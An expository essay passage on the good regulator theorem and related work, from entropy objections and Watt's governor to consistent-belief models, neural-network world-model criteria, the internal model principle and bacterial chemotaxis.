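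One answer is that "good" in the title means good at keeping things regular, and that Conant and Ashby openly define success as minimal H(Z). They hid nothing, but a sponsor who pays for a good regulator of street cleaning wants clean streets. Thobani reports a reviewer's more sympathetic reading, that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. This is reasonable for a thermostat with a dial, but it fails in the city, where the outcome is easiest to hold steady at the wrong level.

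*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) contains a sharper counterexample. A controller senses a fair coin, stores the reading and acts on it, with some chance of error at each stage. One version acts correctly on the stored reading, and the other does the opposite. If each stage errs 10 per cent of the time, each transmits 0.53 bits in both versions, but the correct version succeeds 75.6 per cent of the time and the inverted one 24.4 per cent. Without errors, the success rates are 100 per cent and 0. The entropy of success and failure is also the same for both versions, about 0.80 bits in the noisy case, so Conant and Ashby's measure does not distinguish them either.

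Wentworth replies that we can choose which variable's entropy to minimize, and that a suitable choice takes the goal into account. We shift the utilities so that they are all negative, then attach to each outcome a string of random coin tosses, with one bit for each unit its utility lies below zero. Bad outcomes then carry more randomness than good ones, so a regulator can reduce the total entropy by avoiding them.

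For the hunter who had lost r2, hitting half the birds left 1 bit of entropy and hitting one in twenty left only 0.57 bits. If someone tosses two fair coins after every miss and records the result as part of the outcome, hitting half the birds leaves 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 bits and hitting one in twenty leaves 0.57 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.47 bits, so the better shooting now has the lower entropy.

The match with expected utility is not exact, because the total still includes the entropy of the original outcomes. A commenter worked out that an exact version needs a correction involving the logarithm of each outcome's probability, which makes the number of tosses depend on the regulator's own policy. In a small example like this one, tossing more coins avoids the need for the correction. Four kinds of outcome contribute at most 2 bits of entropy, so with enough tosses per miss, a higher hit rate means lower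 total entropy.

As Wentworth concedes, the construction does not repair the 1970 proof, because Conant and Ashby require the state and the action to determine the outcome, which leaves no room for coin tosses. Harwood's version allows chance in the outcome, so it can include a fixed number of tosses per miss. The entropy objection therefore has the most complete answer of all the objections, though that answer came half a century after the paper.

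### Time, memory and feedback

Commenters on Harwood's post discussed at length whether the theorem applies to any real control system. One could not think of a practical example. A room thermostat senses the temperature it controls and keeps it steady over time, whereas the regulator in the theorem acts once, never observes the outcome and has no effect on the state. The commenter concluded that the theorem does not apply to any of control theory.

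Harwood replied that one could imagine the same game repeating at every time step, with no memory of the last round, and that a policy that minimized entropy would then keep the outcome as constant as possible. Harwood added that the theorem does not cover learning by trial and error. When asked for a practical example that would meet all the objections, Harwood did not offer one and called the setup a toy model.

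Some devices fit the theorem's assumptions reasonably well. An automatic camera measures the light before the shutter opens and picks an exposure. It acts once per picture, does not measure the result and leaves the scene unchanged. The theorem applies to such a camera, but implies only that the simplest optimal camera always picks the same setting in the same light.

The proof is harder to apply to thermostats. Since Conant and Ashby allow the sets to include earlier events, we could divide a thermostat's day into minutes and treat the temperature at the start of each minute as part of the state. But the heating in one minute then changes the state in the next, so the probabilities p(S) depend on the policy, whereas the proof compares policies while holding p(S) fixed. Conant and Ashby's allowance for statistics that drift slowly doesn't help, because here the regulator itself causes the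 change. The commenter is therefore right that the proof does not cover a regulator that acts on the consequences of its own earlier actions.

Later theorists have therefore started again from different definitions. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the world and the regulator are two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and the regulator may or may not respond to the results of its own actions. Success is the difference between two runs:

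Δ = K(record with the regulator off) − K(record with the regulator on),

where K is the length of the shortest program that could print the record. A regulator gets no credit if the record would have been just as simple without it, which disposes of the putter on the sloping green if the ball would have rolled in anyway. "Model" now means that the two programs share information, so that knowing one shortens the description of the other by M bits. The main theorem is that, given the record, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), if shorter programs are more probable to begin with.

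Large improvements with little shared information are therefore heavily penalized, but they remain possible. For example, a machine might print random digits until someone holds down a switch, and then print only zeros. Holding down the switch makes a long record of the output much simpler, yet a program that does this contains almost no information about the machine. Even when time and feedback are included, a regulator can sometimes do well because the system is easy to control.

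Conant and Ashby's theorem, with Wentworth's and Harwood's repairs, applies only to a regulator that has finitely many options and acts once on a system whose state its action cannot change. It shows that at least one of the policies that minimize the outcome's entropy (or maximize its expected utility) involves no chance and depends on the regulator's observation only through the probabilities that the observation gives to the system's possible states.

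## Regulators with no apparent model, and the view that models are an observer's reading

Most working regulators keep responding to the results of their own earlier actions, a case the 1970 theorem does not cover. Many of them work well and seem to have no model of anything. Some philosophers and roboticists have concluded from such cases that even intelligent behaviour may need much less modelling than people suppose.

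### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or its fire burns hotter. James Watt kept the speed steady with a mechanism that millers already used in windmills. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine runs faster, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs slower, the arms drop and the valve opens.

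The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science in 1995. Bechtel (1998), who disagrees with van Gelder, sets out the argument in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Van Gelder compared Watt's governor, which controls the engine's speed without performing calculations, with an imaginary computerized one. The computer would repeatedly measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the target, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, and then adjust the valve. It would need figures for how the valve affects the pressure and how the pressure affects the speed, which amount to a small predictive model of the engine.

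Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, although most people's first thought is that it does. The arms move according to the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where θ is their angle from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction at the hinges. Once the arms settle at a raised angle, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/[l(nω)²], so each speed has its own angle. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 63 degrees when it turns 63 times. But while the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, and the same angle can occur at many different speeds. The valve responds to the angle all the while. Van Gelder argued that the angle therefore fails even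 to correlate with the speed just when the governor has work to do, and that a correlation would not have been enough for representation anyway.

Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. The angle sets the valve, and the valve changes the speed, which is already moving the arms. He thought the idea of one thing standing for another was too simple to describe this relationship, and that coupled equations describe it much better. He added that engineers explain how the governor works without mentioning representations.

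The governor's history is also evidence against Conant and Ashby's advice to designers. Mills used the mechanism before Watt adopted it, and James Clerk Maxwell and others worked out the mathematics of governors only decades later. The governor does have the weakness that Ashby expected of feedback. If the load increases permanently, the arms must hang lower to keep the valve wider open, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

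### Vehicles, robots and evolved agents

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles with very simple wiring. One has two light sensors at the front, each of which slows the wheel on its own side as it receives more light. A lamp to the left slows the left wheel more than the right, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. As it gets closer both wheels slow, and it comes to rest facing the lamp. If someone moves the lamp away, the vehicle follows. Anyone who had not seen the wiring might think the vehicle kept track of where the lamp was.

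Rodney Brooks built real robots on similar lines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Earlier robots, such as Shakey at the research institute SRI and the Cart at Stanford, had used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, planned a path through the model and then moved. Brooks recalled in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) that they were extremely slow and spent most of their computing time on perception and model-building. The Cart's estimates of its position failed when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks's robots followed his principle that "the world is its own best model" and looked at their surroundings again instead of consulting a stored model.

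His best example is Herbert, a robot that searched for soda cans and carried them back to its starting point. Herbert kept no information for longer than three seconds, and the modules that produced its behaviours sent each other no messages. After the laser scanner had steered Herbert to a can, the arm's module detected that the wheels had stopped and began to reach, without receiving any signal that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Herbert followed different rules on the way out and on the way back, such as turning left after going south through a door, and the gap between its fingers determined which set applied. It picked up cans over a hundred times and completed the whole task in one demonstration. It seemed to observers to be planning routes and building maps, but it did neither.

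Randall Beer used simulated evolution, rather than a human designer, to produce small neural networks that controlled simulated agents. The tasks he lists in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents* include telling objects apart, short-term memory and selective attention. In an experiment published in 2003, the agent had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer analysed the network, the body and the falling object as a single system changing over time. He concluded that the network alone does not "know" the difference between the shapes, and that the distinction arises only as the network, the body and the surroundings interact. On his analysis, the agent did not commit to catching or avoiding an object until very near the moment of action.

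### How much the replies recover

In Bechtel's reply to van Gelder, one thing represents another if some further process uses it as a stand-in. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that the valve's linkage could use. The arm angle therefore represents the speed for the valve. It does so despite the lag, because representations can be late or wrong. An instrument built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if it had only ever given false alarms. Bechtel also sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something that it influences. He thinks engineers don't mention representation because the connection is too obvious to mention.

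Bechtel seems right that nobody could understand the governor without knowing that the angle of its arms indicates the engine's speed. But the angle measures only the current speed, and only roughly. Nothing in the governor indicates how heavy the load is or what the engine will do when the valve moves. Bechtel calls the angle a very low-level representation, and he leaves open whether tasks that concern absent things, such as long-range planning, require higher-level ones. Van Gelder may therefore be wrong to withhold the word "representation", but the governor is still a good regulator with no predictive model.

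Brooks's position was also milder than his slogan. He opposed a complete, central model of the world, which he thought both impossible to obtain and unnecessary, but he denied wanting robots with no representations at all. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed in his laboratory, built a map of landmarks in an office, made predictions about them and used the map to find the shortest path to a chosen one. No central program read the map, since each landmark was represented by a small circuit that passed signals to its neighbours. Brooks thought robots needed maps only sometimes. Even Herbert relied on a designer's knowledge of buildings, because it found its way back only if its rules had been chosen carefully.

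In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's experiment, Clark argues that people sometimes know they are making a mistake while they make it. For example, someone reads and understands a sign saying not to flush a broken toilet, but flushes it anyway. An account of this person needs to separate what they knew from what they did. Beer's agent doesn't allow this separation, because its movements are the only evidence of its judgements. Clark suspects that in agents that really know circles from diamonds, researchers will find inner states that code for the difference.

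In a later task, which Beer studied with Paul Williams, the agent met two falling objects in turn and had to catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. This required memory, because information about the first object's size had to last until the second arrived. According to the abstract of Beer's talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, evolution produced some strategies that depended strongly on the body and others that were largely disembodied. The network's share of the work therefore varied between strategies.

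### Regulation as consistent belief

Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that applied to thermostats, vehicles and animals as well as to regulators with obvious models. They describe the regulator, which they call the agent, and its environment as two machines connected to each other. The agent has a set X of internal states, a rule r that gives an action for each state, and a rule u that gives its next state from its present one and a sensor reading. The environment has a set Y of states and a rule e that turns its present state and the agent's action into its next state and a reading. One step of time goes like this:

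1. The agent, in state x, takes the action r(x).
2. The environment moves from y to y′ and produces a reading s, where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).
3. The agent moves to the state u(x, s).

Both machines are deterministic, so the pair (x, y) fixes everything that follows. A disturbance such as the weather has to be part of the environment's state.

An observer then chooses a good set G, the set of all pairs (x, y) that count as acceptable. Since these pairs include the agent's own state, the definition covers a cow regulating the temperature of its brain as well as a thermostat regulating a room. The agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty regulating set R that lies inside G and is forward-closed, meaning that a pair in R now will still be in R at the next step. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever, but the agent doesn't have to cope with every possible starting point.

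The other half of the theorem concerns beliefs. For each agent state x, the observer names a set B(x) of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible. These sets form a consistent belief map if they change as a careful reasoner's would. For each y in B(x), the reasoner works out what the action r(x) would lead to, then discards the cases that would have produced a reading other than s, the one received. The remaining states must all lie in the next belief set, B(u(x, s)). That set can be larger than necessary, because the agent may forget things, but it may never exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

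A simplified version of the household thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. At the end of each minute, the sensor reports "cold" below 20 °C, "hot" above 22 °C and "middle" otherwise. The thermostat has two states, on and off. As before, it switches on at "cold" and off at "hot", and any temperature from 19 to 25 °C is acceptable.

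Left to itself, the room goes round a cycle. With the heating on it warms from 19 to 22, and a minute later it reaches 23 and the thermostat switches off. It then cools to 20, and a minute later it reaches 19 and the thermostat switches on. The eight combinations in this cycle form a regulating set, from which we can read off the beliefs:

B(on) = {19, 20, 21, 22} and B(off) = {20, 21, 22, 23}.

The table checks that they are consistent.

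| State and belief | Possible a minute later | Reading | What the reading leaves | New state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on {19, 20, 21, 22} | {20, 21, 22, 23} | middle | {20, 21, 22} | on {19, 20, 21, 22} |
| on {19, 20, 21, 22} | {20, 21, 22, 23} | hot | {23} | off {20, 21, 22, 23} |
| off {20, 21, 22, 23} | {19, 20, 21, 22} | middle | {20, 21, 22} | off {20, 21, 22, 23} |
| off {20, 21, 22, 23} | {19, 20, 21, 22} | cold | {19} | on {19, 20, 21, 22} |

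In every row, the set in the fourth column is a subset of the new belief. The second row also shows that the thermostat loses information. A perfect reasoner who received the reading "hot" would know that the room was at exactly 23 °C, but the state "off" corresponds to any temperature from 20 to 23 °C.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Given a regulating set R, let B(x) contain every y for which (x, y) is in R. R is forward-closed if, whenever y is in B(x), the next environment state y′ is in the agent's next belief set. Consistency requires the same thing, so the two conditions are equivalent. R lies inside G exactly when the agent's goal is met in every environment state it considers possible. As long as (x, y) is in R, the true state y is in B(x) by definition, so the agent's beliefs are correct. An agent therefore keeps things acceptable from some starting point exactly when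 an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs about its environment, according to which its goal is always met. The proof needs none of the further assumptions behind the internal model principle, control theory's version of the claim.

The theorem distinguishes a working thermostat from a broken one, which the 1970 definition of a model could not do. If someone wires the thermostat backwards, the temperature rises or falls out of the acceptable range from every starting point within it, so no regulating set exists. An observer could still attribute consistent beliefs to the device, for example that the room might be at any temperature, but any such beliefs would allow for some unacceptable temperatures.

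Even when the thermostat works, an observer can interpret it in more than one way. The cycle is not the largest regulating set, since the thermostat would also recover if it started at 24 °C with the heating on. An observer who used the largest set would attribute the beliefs {19, …, 24} to "on" and {20, …, 25} to "off". The same thermostat could also regulate a room that warmed by two degrees a minute, so it equally has a model of that room, whether or not such a room exists. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and think it makes no sense to ask which interpretation is correct unless the question is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. They do not think the choice is arbitrary, because an interpretation is possible only if the system's behaviour has the right pattern.

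We can describe the governor in the same way if we treat its motion as a series of small steps. An observer assigns each position and movement of the arms a belief set, which contains all the engine speeds and loads that can accompany it while the engine is running properly. Van Gelder's lag then causes no difficulty, because a belief set can contain many speeds. Bechtel's representational account and van Gelder's coupled equations can therefore both describe the governor. Virgo and colleagues similarly conclude that models and dynamical coupling "appear to be two sides of the same coin".

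### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop has one state, one action and one possible reading. If it holds the door, the theorem applies to it, and its single belief set is the whole of R. The reasoning attributed to it is that the door is in one of the positions in R, that any of these leads to another position in R, and that the door will therefore still be in R a moment later. This reasoning is consistent and true, and it never changes. R might be enormously complicated, but that complexity belongs to the door and its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and see little reason to take it seriously.

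Their opposite case is a detective who looks for clues and interviews witnesses until only one suspect is left. Suppose the detective's belief set starts with the butler, the cook and the gardener. It shrinks to two members when the detective learns that the cook has an alibi, and to one when the gardener's boots match the footprints. Whenever the detective's state of mind changes, so does the set, and the detective's next action depends on it. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, and they place most of the systems that interest them, including Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents, somewhere between the detective and the doorstop.

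They also use the doorstop to reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start any new regulator by building a model. A carpenter who cuts a wedge of the right shape has made a good regulator, and by the theorem, the wedge then has a model with no further work. A wedge of the right shape found on a beach would have one too. Since every design that works has a model in this sense, the theorem gives a designer no reason to prefer one method of design to another.

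### Whether the claim still says anything

If doorstops have models, the sentence "every good regulator has a model" may be only trivially true. Virgo and colleagues write that the belief map is the regulating set "in disguise". Someone who already knows that a device regulates its surroundings learns nothing more about the device's insides from being told it has a model.

The theorem becomes more informative if we ask which environments allow a trivial model. The thermostat's room does not. Suppose that some regulator of that room, however complicated, had the same belief set in every state, and let m be the highest temperature in the set. If the regulator heats the room, m leads to m + 1, so consistency requires the next belief set to contain m + 1. But the next set is the same set, whose highest temperature is m. If the regulator leaves the heating off, the lowest temperature leads to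 the same contradiction. So every good regulator of this room must have beliefs that vary with its state. A room so well insulated that it stayed at 21 °C would allow a trivial model, because an object that does nothing, such as a doorstop, could regulate it.

"Every good regulator of this room has a non-trivial model" is therefore a real claim, but it depends on the room and the range of acceptable temperatures, just as the hunter's constant policy depended on the better gun. Virgo and colleagues offer no general measure of non-triviality and say that much more work on it is possible. Their theorem also covers only deterministic machines and regulation that never fails, and they say extending it to probabilities is not straightforward.

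Even a non-trivial model can contain very little. The thermostat's model consists of two overlapping sets of temperatures. Predicting the room's temperature would require the rule that the room warms by a degree a minute, and that rule appears only in the observer's calculations. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the thermostat has a predictive model.

### Looking inside

A model that belongs partly to the observer is unlikely to satisfy people who want to know what a brain or neural network has learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria that researchers can test by examining a network's internal activity. They do not assume that perfect performance requires a model. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think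 it unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let w be the state of the living room, α(w) what the camera records, f the first part of the network's computation, and m(w) a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some function g can recover this description from its internal activity:

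g(f(α(w))) = m(w) for every w.

In practice they expect this to hold only approximately. Without further limits, the definition would be as loose as the one in the doorstop example, because we could choose any g, call its output a description of the world, and find a model in every network. So both g and m must be simple. Usually g is a linear function, a weighted sum of the network's activity, and m should be a description a person can understand.

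Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude other trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could have extracted it from the input. It is *emergent* only if no simple function could extract it from the output, since a network trained to report the robot's position would obviously contain it. It is *causal* if it affects what the network does, so that altering the internal activity to indicate another position changes the robot's movements to match.

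They wrote these conditions for neural networks, but the conditions can also be applied to the governor. The arm angle is causal, because lifting the arms by hand closes the valve. It isn't learned, because the governor's input is the rotation of the spindle, which already gives the engine's speed more accurately than the arms do. It isn't emergent either, because the valve's opening reveals the angle. By this standard, Bechtel's representation is real but trivial. The small thermostat fails for a simpler reason, which is that its only internal state is the same as its output.

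The tests are harder to pass than they look. Researchers have found that language models contain linear representations of where places are on Earth. But statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so Li and colleagues want more evidence before they say that language models have learned one.

One of their clearest successes is from 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they held it at another, the text was unfavourable. This makes the neuron a causal model of one aspect of the reviewer's state of mind, though an incomplete one, since it doesn't determine which character comes next. (A later paper questioned how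 much the neuron matters to the network's predictions.)

The criteria cover only whether a network represents the present state of the world. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out whether it can predict what its actions would do, so a network that met every criterion might still lack the kind of predictive model a central bank wants. They also warn that a network can contain a model but rely on it only partly. For example, a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally, but closer study showed that it also uses various brittle rules of thumb to make its predictions.

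## Control theory's narrower claim that a controller must model the disturbance

Under a permanently heavier load, Watt's governor leaves the engine running slightly slow. According to the internal model principle, if a controller is to remove such an error completely, and keep doing so when the properties of the regulated system shift, it must act on the error and contain an internal model, a part that reproduces the dynamics generating the disturbance. Wonham and Francis (1976) proved this in *The internal model principle of control theory*. The controller does not need a copy of the whole regulated system (the plant).

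### Removing the last of the error

Suppose an autopilot holds a ship on a compass heading in a steady crosswind that would otherwise turn it 10 degrees off course. Let d = 10 be the effect of the wind, u the correction from the rudder, and y the remaining error:

y = u + d.

A proportional controller makes the correction proportional to the error, u = −Ky. Substituting this gives y = 10/(1 + K), so K = 4 leaves an error of 2 degrees. The error cannot reach zero, because the rudder would then be straight and the wind would push the ship off course again. A larger K shrinks the error, to 0.1 degrees at K = 99, but it can make the steering unstable if the rudder responds late. If it responds to the compass reading from one step earlier, the errors at K = 4 are 10, −30, 130 and keep growing. With that delay, the error settles only if K is below 1, and it settles at more than 5 degrees.

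An integral controller also uses the last reading, but it adds −ky to its previous correction instead of starting afresh:

next u = u − ky.

Since the wind is steady, the next error is (1 − k)y. With k = ½, the error halves at every step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction u | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −8.75 | −9.375 |
| Error y | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The error goes to zero for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1 it reaches zero in one step, and for k between 1 and 2 it changes sign at each step as it shrinks. At k = 2 it alternates between 10 and −10 forever.

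Engineers understood this contrast long before the theorem. According to *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022), work at Bell Telephone Laboratories had established by the 1930s that feedback alone needs high gain (a large K) to reduce the final error, while adding an internal model removes the error with moderate gain. One such model is the integrator in the widely used proportional–integral–derivative controller.

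### A model of the wind but not of the ship

When the error is zero, the integral controller's rule becomes "next u = u", so it can generate any constant signal. The steady wind follows the same rule, "next d = d". In this sense the controller contains a model of a steady wind. The designer builds in the rule that the wind is constant, and the errors supply the particular value.

An autopilot with no compass could also cancel this wind by fixing u at −10, but only until the wind or the rudder's effect changed. Suppose a lighter cargo makes the rudder 20 per cent more effective, so that y = 1.2u + d. The fixed correction now leaves an error of −2 degrees. The integral controller with k = ½ still drives the error to zero, multiplying it by 0.4 at each step. The error would also go to zero for any other rudder effectiveness between 0 and 4 times the original.

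The theorem needs a requirement of this kind because, as Sontag (2002) points out in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly but contains no model. Sontag describes the internal model principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical conditions.

The integral controller contains no estimate of the rudder's effectiveness, but its designer must know which way the rudder turns the ship, because otherwise every correction could increase the error. The stored value also does not directly give the strength of the wind. With a rudder twice as effective, the integrator settles at −5, so one can work out the wind's effect from the stored value only by knowing the rudder's effectiveness.

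### Other disturbances need other models

If a regular swell replaces the wind and its effect cycles through 10, 0, −10, 0, the integral controller with k = ½ makes matters worse. Its errors settle into the cycle 12, −4, −12, 4, because it keeps correcting for a push that has already changed.

The swell follows the rule that its effect two steps from now will be the opposite of its effect now. A controller can copy that rule and add a correction for the error:

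u two steps later = −u + ½y.

If the controller starts with no correction, the errors at successive peaks and troughs are 10, −5, 2.5 and −1.25, and they keep shrinking to zero. The controller is then an oscillator that swings at the right frequency by itself, because its model fixes the frequency. The errors set the size and timing of the swings. But against a steady wind, this oscillator would leave an error of 13.3 degrees, which is worse than no control.

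In continuous time, the equation du/dt = 0 generates constants, and the pair dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −ω²x₁ generates sinusoids of frequency ω. A controller that must remove both kinds of disturbance needs both generators.

Unlike the household thermostat, the oscillator can predict the disturbance. If the compass stuck at zero error once the ship was on course, the autopilot would still turn the rudder against each wave at the right moment. But the oscillator doesn't predict what would happen if the autopilot turned the rudder differently, so it isn't the kind of model that a central bank's economists want.

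The disturbance and the plant are harder to separate when the plant is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes. For example, suppose cancelling the swell required a correction proportional to the square of its effect. The square of a sine wave is a constant plus a wave at twice the frequency, so the controller would have to generate those two signals instead of the swell itself. Bin and colleagues explain that the controller must in general reproduce the action that keeps the error at zero, which depends on the plant as well as the disturbance. They also cite a proof that no regulator with a finite number of state variables can keep the error at exactly zero under arbitrary changes to a nonlinear plant.

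### How inferior error control is

Conant and Ashby called error control inferior because it can never remove all variation from the outcome. The autopilot uses only the error, yet its steady-state error falls to zero. Once it has stored the right correction, it needs no further information about the wind, as long as the wind continues to follow the same rule.

There is still a transient error. When the wind first rises, the ship turns the full 10 degrees before the rudder moves. The integrator then reaches −10 only by adding up errors, each multiplied by −k, so the errors must sum to 10/k. With k = ½, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which sum to 20. An autopilot that measured the wind directly could avoid these errors, but only if it had an accurate figure for how strongly the rudder acts.

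The difference matters little if the wind changes once a day, because nearly all the readings are close to zero, but if the wind shifts every few steps, most are taken during transients. Conant and Ashby were therefore right about the best possible result, but error control can still perform well when disturbances are persistent or regular.

### How a bacterium adapts

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by swimming in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as aspartate rises, a signalling enzyme becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. The enzyme's activity then returns towards its old level even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this adaptation, or perfect adaptation if the activity returns exactly to its old level.

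Earlier work by Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler gave evidence that this return stays precise despite dramatic changes in the amounts and reaction rates of the proteins involved. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) attributed this robustness to integral control. They showed that integral control is inherent in the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model of the pathway, and argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of it.

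The integrator is chemical. Enzymes attach methyl groups to the cell's receptors and remove them, and the number attached serves as a memory. In the model that Sontag analyses, let B be the total concentration of receptors in the form that can be active, and let y be the shortfall of activity below its resting level, suitably scaled. Then

dB/dt = y.

B rises while activity is below its resting level, falls while activity is above it, and stays constant when activity is at that level. B corresponds to the autopilot's stored correction, and the attractant corresponds to the wind.

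Biologists cannot easily separate such a cell into a plant and a controller, or test whether it would adapt under every change to one of them. Sontag therefore proved a version of the principle that replaces the robustness requirement with a requirement that the output respond to sudden changes in the input, which rules out a system that always outputs zero.

The bacterium models a constant background. Its integrator does not represent where the food is, how the concentration varies from place to place, or what the cell would meet if it turned. When the cell swims towards food, the concentration keeps rising, and a single integrator cannot fully cancel a steady rise. In the ship example, a wind whose effect grew by 1 degree per step would leave a permanent error of 1/k, or 2 degrees with k = ½. This error would be a defect in an autopilot, but it helps the bacterium by keeping tumbling low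 while conditions improve. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the integral feedback as implementing a differentiator, a device that responds to change over time.

Real adaptation is slower and less exact than the word "perfect" suggests. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* reports that it takes about ten minutes after a one-millimolar dose of aspartate. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that, for each of the several attractants tested, adaptation became gradually less precise as the initial stimulus grew stronger.

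*An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) extends the theorem from perfect regulation to the imperfect regulation found in real cells. In the paper's model of the receptors, adaptation is exact only if an enzyme removes methyl groups at the same rate from active receptors with and without attractant attached. If the rates differ slightly, the cell's activity fails to return to its resting level by a correspondingly small amount, and its integrator becomes approximate to a similar degree.

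Their general theorem covers systems that approach perfect adaptation smoothly as some such difference shrinks to zero. It does not imply that every system with a small error contains an integrator. The proportional autopilot with K = 99 left only 1 per cent of the wind's effect and had no integrator, so the evidence for an integrator in *E. coli* has to come from the chemistry as well as from the precision of its adaptation.

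### The assumptions behind the general version

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restated the principle for systems made of plain sets and functions, without requiring linear equations. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examined the line of work behind this version and identified four assumptions:

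1. The environment changes by its own rule, unaffected by anything else. The plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once the system has settled on target, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

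The integral autopilot with k = 1 meets all four in a steady wind. The household thermostat fails the third, because it must keep responding to "hot" and "cold" even while the temperature is acceptable. Baltieri and colleagues note that a controller that has to react to noise to keep an outcome within a margin also fails it.

They find only the fourth assumption difficult to motivate. If the ship had two rudders, each with its own integrator, the rudders could cancel the wind with corrections of −5 and −5, or −8 and −2, depending on where they started. Regulation would be perfect, but a single state of the wind would be compatible with many states of the ship.

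Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a structure-preserving copy that may merge states. From the first three assumptions they prove that the settled controller is a model of the whole settled system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. They need the fourth to reach the usual conclusion that the controller is a model of the environment alone. Wonham also assumes that the controller's states over time are enough to tell the environment's states apart, and so obtains a copy that merges none of them.

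The proof from the first three assumptions is short, and a reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on LessWrong, objected that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, but said the theorem's proponents think the assumptions hold naturally when a controller is doing its job. The thermostat and the two rudders show that a controller can do its job without meeting those assumptions.

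Wonham justifies the third assumption better. If regulation stays perfect while the environment and the plant vary widely enough, the controller provably runs on its own once it is on target. Robustness then implies both the feedback structure and the internal model. But Wonham says that the principle captures "only a primitive 'intelligence'" and leaves questions about learning and adaptation open.

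Thobani objects to calling the result a model. On a bicycle with front suspension, the spring's length varies with the height of the ground under the wheel. Thobani argues that the spring can therefore meet the theorem's criteria for an internal model, though few people would say that it models the terrain. The bicycle tilts at every bump, so it is not a case of lasting perfect regulation, but Thobani is objecting to the definition of an internal model. The objection is strong for a spring or an integrator, which predicts only that conditions will stay the same. It is weaker for the oscillator, which predicts an incoming wave.

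### The link to Bayesian reasoning

In Bayesian filtering, a reasoner tracks something that changes by predicting the change and then correcting the prediction with a new observation. Baltieri and colleagues show that every internal model in the control theorists' sense can be interpreted as a Bayesian filter. They use sets of possibilities instead of probabilities, much like the belief sets an observer can attribute to a thermostat.

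Each controller state corresponds to the set of all system states that the model translates into it. Suppose a full description of the ship's surroundings includes the phase of the swell and whether a distant lighthouse is lit, but only the swell affects the ship. The controller state that matches a crest then corresponds to two possibilities, a crest with the light on or with it off. The controller's next state corresponds to the next phase of the swell, again with the light on or off. The sets change as a consistent reasoner's beliefs would, provided the reasoner's rule for how the surroundings change also leaves open whether the light is on.

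This is a very simple filter, because a controller that is on target runs on its own and its next belief is the same whatever it observes. Its belief sets also never overlap, unlike the thermostat's. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is more general. It includes the detective with the list of suspects, while the internal model principle covers only controllers that no longer need observations once they are on target.

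## The case that being good at many goals requires a model

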